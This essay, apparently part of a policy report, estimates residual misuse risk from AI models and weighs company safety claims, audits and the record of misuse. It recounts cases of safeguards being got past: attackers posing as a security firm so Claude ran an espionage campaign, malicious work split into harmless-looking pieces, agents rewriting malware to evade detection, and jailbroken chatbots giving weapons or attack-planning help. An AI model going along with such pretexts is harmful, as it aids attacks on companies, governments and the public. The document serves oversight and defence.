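*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI and other institutions, models attacks in much more detail but leaves out safeguards. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. In each, the expected harm depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

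The researchers represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. It starts with an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Those scores affect the estimates for each step of the attack, such as getting into a computer network, and for the number of attackers and the damage. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the researchers multiply together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. (Developers should treat layers of safeguards in the same way, by estimating how often each fails once the previous one has failed.) The researchers then draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to calculate a range for the total harm.

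Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by altering an open-weight model. In the uplift model's terms, they estimate p_pre and set E(r) to zero. This assumption is roughly correct for an open-weight model. For a safeguarded model, the resulting estimate is the harm to expect if the safeguards fail completely.

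In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated harm. Depending on the scenario, AI added attackers or attempts, made success more likely, or made each success more damaging. If that is right, the uplift model may miss much of the increase because it keeps the number of attempts and the damage from each success fixed.

The estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

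The networks also run in one direction, from capability to harm. To learn from a year without attacks, an analyst would have to add the state of the safeguards and reason backwards from the absence of harm, as in the formula at the start.

### Residual-risk estimates in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers, whom it does not name, have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate residual risk. It suggests combining data on the effort needed to evade safeguards with expert estimates of attackers' resources and patience, much as Clymer and colleagues do.

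In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues published a calculation with similar inputs in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate the extra cyber harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They treat safeguards much more simply than the uplift model does, using a single multiplier for how exposed the AI model is. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for published weights.

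The researchers find that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. They chose the parameters themselves and present the results as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm rises in proportion to this damage, the permitted exposure would be 7.5% at the low end of the interval and 0.75% at the high end. The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect fit, because it comes from laws about single incidents and the researchers apply it to a yearly total.

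The result still shows that such a limit would be hard to meet when the effectiveness of safeguards is uncertain. Suppose a developer gives access only to vetted customers, and there is a 5% chance that the arrangement fails and leaves the model as exposed as a public one. Average exposure is then at least 5% of a public model's, more than three times the permitted level, even if the restrictions are otherwise perfect. Anterola and colleagues describe their figure as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing restricted-access system meets it.

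Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers residual-risk analysis feasible for advanced AI and recommends a practice from other safety-critical industries, in which the developer documents everything it did to reduce each risk. A "risk owner" then takes responsibility for either accepting the remaining risk or spending more to reduce it.

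### Do the numbers create false confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that company safety policies imply more confidence than anyone should have. The paper belongs to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series in which authors express their own views. The five policies they reviewed list dangers the companies foresee but do not allow for any they missed. Several treat a test result as an upper limit on what a model can do, though it is only a lower bound. None provides for estimating the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability, or the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

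The criticism is older than the uplift model, but part of it applies. The safety case has to claim that the developer studied the only route by which its model could raise the risk above the limit. The estimate leaves out any unforeseen route, however dangerous. A developer could at least add an allowance for such routes. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a second route, as dangerous as the first and with no working safeguards, would add $9 million a year to the estimate. But nobody has a good way to choose that probability, and Collman and colleagues think the gaps in developers' understanding are vast.

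Clymer and colleagues answer the general worry about uncertainty by arguing that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than no model. Collman and colleagues would probably agree on this point. They ask companies to publish estimates of total risk, safeguard reliability and the residual risk they will accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They object that companies keep going without showing any such calculation, and they doubt that an honest one would justify continuing. The uplift model cannot resolve that disagreement because it covers only misuse, and Collman and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that nobody can control.

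The reply seems right if the developer reports the uncertainty with the estimate. A developer without a model still has to decide whether to release, and its assumptions about attackers stay hidden. With a model, a critic can replace the assumed number of attempts or the shape of p_pre and see how much the estimate changes. In the worked example, changing only the shape of that curve moves the expected harm between $10 million and $100 million, so a report of "$50 million" without the range would deserve the criticism. The developer also chooses the experts, pays the red team and sets the limit, so the estimate is only as trustworthy as its inputs, which outsiders can seldom check.

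## Company claims about safeguards that no outsider has checked

Most people who have to judge a model's safeguards have never tested them, so they depend on what the developer says. A claim that the safeguards work is some evidence that they do, since a developer that knows they are useless may hesitate to make it. But the developer has commercial reasons to make the claim either way, so the claim should usually change an outsider's estimate very little.

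### How far a claim should move belief

Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a model's safeguards are effective. Of developers with effective safeguards, 95% would say that they work. So would 80% of developers with ineffective ones, some because they are mistaken and some because they exaggerate. (These numbers and those in the examples below are illustrative.) Bayes' rule gives:

P(effective | claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

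An audit is much more informative if ineffective safeguards usually fail it. If 90% of effective safeguards pass and only 20% of ineffective ones do, a pass raises the probability that a safeguard is effective to 0.82. The next table also shows the chance of harm in a model's first period of use. It uses the formula from the first section and assumes a 50% chance that the model is capable and a *q* of 0.6.

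| What the outsider learns | Belief that the safeguards work | Chance of harm in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The developer claims that they work | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| The developer makes no such claim | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The safeguards pass an audit | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| The safeguards fail an audit | 0.11 | 0.27 |

A developer's silence about its safeguards is far more informative than a claim that they are good, because nearly every developer with good safeguards would have mentioned them. So an outsider reading a safety report should check which of the usual assurances are missing.

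A developer may make the same claim in a report, a blog post and several interviews, but repeating it adds no evidence because every version comes from the same people with the same information. An outsider who mistakenly treated ten repetitions as independent would reach a probability of 0.85, higher than after the audit.

Many announcements claim that the safeguards work and also admit that the model may be dangerous. The admission is more credible than the claim because it goes against the company's interests. In the example in the section on Claude Opus 4, news of strong safeguards raised the estimated probability that the model has dangerous capabilities from 0.30 to 0.63. If the accompanying claim raises the estimated probability that the safeguards work only from 0.50 to 0.54, an announcement meant to reassure people should nearly double their estimate of the chance of harm in the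 first period, from 0.09 to 0.17.

### What makes a claim worth more

A developer's claim is stronger evidence when the developer would have had trouble making it if it were false. Publishing the methods helps because other people can then look for mistakes. When Anthropic reported that four people had got past its earlier classifiers on all eight questions in a public challenge, readers could judge for themselves how robust the classifiers were, which they could not have done if the company had only called them "robust".

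A tester's approval also means more if the tester has shown that it will publish bad results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The review covered automated research, not misuse, but METR's approval should carry more weight in future because METR has publicly withheld it in this case.

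A company that controls publication can make an audit much less informative. Suppose it hires three auditors, whose results are independent, and publishes only the best result. At least one auditor will pass ineffective safeguards 49% of the time, so a published pass raises belief that the safeguards work only to 0.67. With a single auditor, an outsider still has to decide what it means when no result is published. If the outsider knows that a review took place and that the company suppresses every failure, the absence of a result lowers belief to 0.11. If half of the favourable reviews also go unpublished, perhaps because of delays, belief falls only to 0.38. An auditor who is free to publish removes most of this guesswork.

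The result also has to apply to the product people use. If there is a 30% chance that the developer has not switched on the audited safeguards for some important group of users, the pass leaves only a 57% chance that the safeguards are both effective and in use for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar gap in August 2026. Its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, and nothing suggests that any of them misused the model. But even a highly skilled red team could not have discovered the gap by attacking the public product. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, but its other statements about which users its safeguards cover are now somewhat less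 credible.

### What companies used to report

Before 2025, most companies published too little for an outsider to tell whether a model was unable to do a dangerous task or was refusing to. Bowen and colleagues, whose chatbot tests are described earlier, surveyed safety reports from this period and found that companies rarely reported tests of the same model both with and without its safeguards.

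Of the three companies, OpenAI came closest to showing how much its safeguards changed a model's answers. Its report on o1 compared versions with and without safeguards on questions about weapons and described the methods. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often that version refused or how the safeguarded version performed. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. It said that the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no rates. Google also let customers fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

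Meta described the results of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single public sentence, saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. In separate hacking tests, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", although they still refused some requests. Alibaba published a brief test of refusals for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety tests.

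The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

### When safety came to depend on safeguards

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. By late August, all four said that their best models might have such capabilities and that safeguards kept the models safe. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) compared what each company had published to support this.

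He looked at safeguards on the public product and at protection of the weights against theft. He used a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for weight protection. He thought the models of the time needed SL3, the middle level, because criminals might steal the weights and spread them. Protection against states would require SL5.

| Company and models | Published about safeguards on the public product | Published about theft of the weights |
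|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A plan based on classifiers, with decent evidence of robustness | Protection against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups, but not against many insiders |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | A similar plan, also with decent evidence | A statement that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, with no substantive detail |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Almost nothing, and no measure of robustness | A claim to meet SL2, without supporting evidence |
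| xAI: Grok 4 | "Filters" that it did not describe, and a refusal rate of 99% or more even without them | A claim to stop motivated attackers other than states, without supporting evidence |

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had published the best evidence on misuse of the public product, although neither its report nor OpenAI's was a full safety case. It was also unclear whether companies always kept their safeguards on, and Anthropic's later disclosure about contractors showed that this doubt was justified.

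An outsider can give a modest security claim considerable credit without an audit, but the security it describes may not be enough to make the model safe. Google DeepMind gave no evidence that it met SL2, a level of protection against model theft, but Stein-Perlman believed the claim because it was modest for a company with Google's experience. He thought, however, that SL2 was too low. He did not believe xAI's much stronger claim, which went beyond even what Google said about its own security.

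xAI's refusal rate was at least specific enough to check. It said that Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests in its test by default, and 1% under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman reports that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. He allows that xAI may have designed narrow safeguards that work well on other requests. Still, an outsider should put more weight on that simple check than on a percentage from a test that nobody outside the company had seen.

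The comparison measures only what companies disclosed, and a company could have excellent safeguards but say little about them. As the first example showed, however, silence is also evidence, and Google DeepMind had a strong incentive to publish good results if it had them. FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard later gave some support to the ranking, though its random search did not distinguish between the four companies on biology, the subject of the 2025 claims.

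### Reporting in 2026

The leading companies now publish more. Anthropic issues long risk reports. The February report has a section on how often effective universal jailbreaks became available and how the company fixed them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, adds a section on what the company redacts and why. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. This makes the rest of the card more believable, because the result was unfavorable to OpenAI.

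The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with a range of outside testers. Anthropic leads in the other five areas. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. These grades cover much more than misuse safeguards, so they are weak evidence about whether a particular classifier works. They are more useful for judging how far to trust a company's unsupported claims.

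A company may also publish independent assessments in some cases but not others. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risk for that model. The reviewers thought one was warranted because Anthropic's case relied largely on subjective evidence and the company was less confident than before.

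### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing and training.

The worry about helping attackers is justified for some details. A company that published its classifier's labels and exact policy wording would give every attacker the advantages that the AI Security Institute had with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it could safely publish details such as how many hours its testers worked, how many universal jailbreaks they found and which users the safeguards cover. Outsiders could learn a lot about the safeguards from these details, which would be of little use to attackers.

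Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, but the two reasons are hard to separate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes disputes over information that companies consider valuable intellectual property and that evaluators need to judge risk. Avoiding trade secrets would not resolve these disputes, because how a company trained a model may affect how dangerous it is.

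Bowen and colleagues propose that companies confidentially give their full methods and results to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary. Government agencies would also get access to a version of each model without safeguards. At a minimum, companies would say publicly whether each model had crossed a stated capability threshold, without giving exact scores.

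This seems the best available answer, since it keeps dangerous details away from attackers without leaving the company to judge itself. But the public must then trust the government body, which may be reluctant to embarrass a company that gives it access voluntarily. A summary would be about as useful as publishing the whole test if it included how long the testers took to break the safeguards and on which version, but it is almost useless if it includes only a statement that the institute "worked with" the developer.

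### What the law would check

California's SB 53, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to publish and comply with their safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that a developer fully followed its framework even if the safeguards described in it are easy to defeat.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve frameworks included some form of accountability, but only seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

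Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Code's second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, also called for comparing the model's risk with and without its safeguards. The EU's AI Act lets authorities evaluate models themselves, with access to source code where necessary, so they need not rely on the developer's figures.

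Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but how much an audit should change beliefs depends on what the auditors check. The audit in the worked example was informative because 80% of ineffective safeguards failed it. If auditors check only whether the paperwork is complete, and 90% of ineffective safeguards pass along with 95% of effective ones, a pass raises the probability that a safeguard is effective only from 0.50 to 0.51.

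### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Both also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

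By December, several arrangements were in place:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto. |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Access is narrower, and SecureBio needs approval to publish. |
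| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff have four months. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A six-week pilot starts in early December. Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. |

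METR also has agreements with OpenAI on alignment and monitoring. A fourth company, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Very little of this work would check a claim about misuse. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. A favourable report from Apollo or Transluce would therefore hardly change the estimate of how well OpenAI stops customers from using its models for harm. SecureBio's review comes closest to addressing that question, but it has the weakest publication rights in the table. Anthropic says it may expand those rights later. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, which is a good sign, but outsiders should still be somewhat suspicious of a long silence about the current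 one.

Most public criticism has been about OpenAI's terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and can choose which employees they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

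Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

How much these limits matter depends on the claim. To find out whether a jailbreak works, a tester needs the deployed model and enough time, but not the company's internal messages. However, those messages, or a conversation with the right engineer, could be the only way to learn that the company had switched off a classifier for some users.

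Restrictions on outside evaluators do less damage when the evaluators can describe what they were not allowed to examine, because readers can then trust the conclusions less to account for the missing evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

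Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it will pay the consultancy Accenture for an evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Accenture may well do careful work, but an outsider should assume that it would approve ineffective safeguards somewhat more often than METR would, and should therefore give its approval less weight.

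These arrangements are new, and the work of Apollo and Transluce will run into 2027, so anyone judging a model in December 2026 must rely mostly on the companies' own statements, occasional outside red-teaming and METR's earlier reviews.

### A default for an unchecked safeguard

When nobody independent has tested a safeguard, an outsider would do better to start from how often similar claims have survived testing than to assume that the safeguard works as described or that it does nothing. If six of ten comparable claims survived, the outsider might start with a probability near 0.6 that this one would too, with a wide margin because ten is a small sample.

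"Comparable" should mean the same kind of attacker and domain, and if possible the same company. The record against skilled teams is poor, since by December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It is much better against novices who copy public attacks, at least for Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

The outsider should then use a range of effectiveness that includes zero. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the safeguards prevent nothing, a 40% chance that they prevent half of misuse and a 30% chance that they prevent 80%. On average they prevent 44%. That is below the break-even point of 53% in the example about Claude Opus 4, so news of these safeguards should still raise the outsider's estimate of harm. If an audit ruled out only the possibility that they prevent nothing, the average would rise to 63%, above the break-even point.

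The estimate also needs a date, because developers may later weaken their safeguards. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed for weakening safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge such a change. If a developer has made no such promise, outsiders should trust an old claim less with each new version of the model.

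## The record of misuse: what few known harms show

People who distrust companies' claims about their safeguards often turn to the record of real harm, because a company can choose what to publish about its safeguards but could hardly hide a catastrophe. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and its rivals since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and nobody has publicly traced a large-scale killing to a chatbot's help. Some people conclude that the models cannot be very dangerous.

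### The argument from few known harms

In a careful version of this argument, models can provide a great deal of information, but the main obstacles to an attack are a lack of materials, practical skill and the wish to kill strangers. On this view, better information changes little. If models had removed a real obstacle, we would expect some sign by now, such as more plots or novices getting further than they used to. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view, since novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them.

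Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that making a model that nobody can misuse is like making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A phishing email, for example, is harmful because of who sends it and where its link leads, and a model asked to write a persuasive email has neither piece of information. On this view, most defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters, and we should judge a model's risk against what attackers could do without it.

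*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts several of their points but argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to decide case by case. That seems right to me for engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on context also weakens the argument from few known harms.

If harm depends on who uses a model and with what tools, a record of few known harms reflects past attackers and tools, and either can change while the model stays the same.

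### When silence is informative

How much a quiet year should change beliefs depends on how likely known harm was if the model had the dangerous capability. Take a model without safeguards and a prior of 0.5, and apply the formula from the first section:

| Chance of known harm per year from a capable model | Belief in capability after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
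| 20% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.495 | 0.475 |

About 45 quiet years in the last row would lower belief as much as one quiet year does in the first row.

For a biological weapon, the chance of known harm within a year can easily be as low as 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that five groups a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, and each has a 1% chance of eventually succeeding. Half of the attempts finish within the year, and investigators link 80% of successes to the model. The chance of known harm is then about 5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%. If every project took at least two years, the first year would produce no known harm whatever the model could do, and belief should stay at 0.50. Developers now replace their best models within months, so the record of any one model is usually too short to cover a slow project.

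The record is no more reassuring about risk. Four years without an event are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of up to 0.75 events a year. In the 2% example, the chance of harm in the year after a quiet one is still about 1%. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected toll for that year would be about 10,000 deaths.

The absence of known harms is much better evidence when those harms would be frequent, quick and visible. If a model could help thousands of criminals break into companies within hours, a year without such break-ins would be strong evidence that it lacked the skill or that its safeguards worked. The argument from few known harms is therefore strongest for cybercrime, where harms are now being reported, and weakest for the rare disasters that people most often apply it to.

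### Biology: suspicious requests and no known attack

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of attempted biological misuse. It describes five cases in which people outside Anthropic's supported regions, or hiding behind resellers, used Claude for research that could contribute to weapons.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
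| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the requests. |
| Planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals | The classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models. |
| A grant application on how poxviruses disable immune defences | Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the classifiers did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. |
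| Two projects on venoms and toxins | The classifiers hardly interfered, by design, since they target known weapons and novices. |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. It also judges that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical. The cases are therefore good evidence that skilled people with access to dangerous viruses want to use these models and will evade controls to do so, but weak evidence that a model has brought anyone closer to a weapon. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's reading of the cases because it withheld the names of institutions and countries. That reading also supports Anthropic's own proposal to reserve the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users.

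Less expert users have asked more openly. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025. The model gave some of them step-by-step instructions, which experts considered alarmingly accurate. Another summary, Mediafax's *WSJ*, adds that OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell real attempts from tests of the chatbot. OpenAI seems to have alerted the FBI in a later case. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that Brazilian police then arrested a man who had allegedly discussed killing his son and sought information about ricin. He denies any such intention, and prosecutors had not charged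 him when a court released him in August.

None of these accounts describes a completed biological attack, but some harm could escape notice. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Monitoring is difficult too, because ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day. A filter that flagged only one request in a million would still give reviewers about 2,500 cases a day.

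Safeguards also cannot fully explain the absence of attacks. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. However, such attacks are so rare that their absence, even when safeguards fail, is only weak evidence that the chatbots' plans were useless. Outside biology, The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases, in countries from Finland to Singapore, in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, though this does not show that the chatbots' answers made a difference.

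### Cyberattacks from GTG-1002 to ARTEX

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It announced the findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. The law firm Paul, Weiss, summarising the case in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, wrote that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

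By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software stopped detecting it. In another case, criminals took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

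The largest wave of misuse came from outside the leading companies' products. ARTEX is a free, open-source program that gives instructions to a language model of the user's choice and carries out the resulting attack. The FBI warned on 13 November that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use it to run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies kept spreading.

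On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the agency declined to give a number. Security firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder after the warnings, but the agency's statement establishes that serious AI-assisted attacks on governments are happening.

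It is harder to say who did what. On 4 December, The New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach systems at several agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert had neither connected ARTEX to those breaches nor blamed China for them. People can also blame AI for harms it didn't cause. A series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks in the same days as the FBI's alert, but according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, no evidence had emerged that ARTEX caused any of them.

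These attacks are a good test of the idea that we should judge risk against what attackers could do anyway. CISA found that the tools do not change hackers' tactics but let them attack more organisations faster. A skilled team may well have been able to carry out any one of these intrusions without AI, as a defender of the argument from few known harms could point out. But total harm also depends on how many intrusions there are and how many people can attempt them. We should therefore compare the total number of successful attacks with and without the models, since a model can raise that total without making any new kind of attack possible.

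### What one confirmed misuse settles

Unlike years without known misuse, a confirmed case settles that the model could help with that task. If Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate, Claude could carry out much of an espionage operation in September 2025. Like a pass in a capability test, the case gives a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The bound applies to that version of the model and that kind of task, so the case is little evidence about capabilities in biology.

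A known harm is evidence that a model is dangerous only if the model was involved and its help mattered. Suppose investigators know that an attacker used a chatbot but not what it contributed, and that attackers of this kind succeed 30% of the time without useful help and 60% of the time with it. A successful attack then raises the probability that the model gives useful help from a prior of 0.5 to only 0.67. Logs that show the model did the work are much stronger evidence, but usually only the company that runs the model has them. ARTEX works with many models, so proof that attackers used it is weak evidence about any particular one.

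Help with a weapons project may also lead to no harm. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. The model contributed to the work, but the case does not show that the group could have finished the weapon with Claude's help.

A confirmed misuse also lowers confidence in the safeguards, by an amount that depends on how many attempts were made. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts and that they stop only 50%. If the only attempt got through, the probability that they stop 99% falls to 0.02. If there were 100 attempts and the observer knows only that at least one got through, it falls only to 0.39, because even safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would probably have let one through. Companies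 that disclose a failure rarely disclose the number of attempts. Anthropic came close when it reported that Claude refused nine in ten of an Iranian operator's openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into harmless-looking pieces, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to someone who has learned to do that.

### Counting banned accounts

Companies sometimes cite the number of accounts they have banned as a measure of their vigilance, and critics cite the same number as a measure of misuse. It can't serve as either by itself. Suppose a company bans 20 accounts for misuse in one year and 40 in the next:

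| | First year | Second year, if misuse doubled | Second year, if detection improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts misusing the model | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Share that the company detects | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Bans | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Accounts it misses | 80 | 160 | 60 |

Bans double in both cases, but undetected misuse doubles in one and falls by a quarter in the other.

Accounts are also a poor unit of measurement. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send its own customers' requests to Claude, while a single account in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The number of accounts banned could therefore be very different from the number of people or organisations stopped. The stated reason for a ban can also be misleading. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional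 rules. Bans may not last either, as the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days.

A company could make its misuse figures more useful by estimating the share of misuse that it detects. It could have testers open 50 accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 20 of the 50 accounts, then 40 bans of real users would suggest that about 100 real accounts were being misused. Real attackers may hide better than the testers, in which case the true number would be higher.

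### Attackers who move to another model

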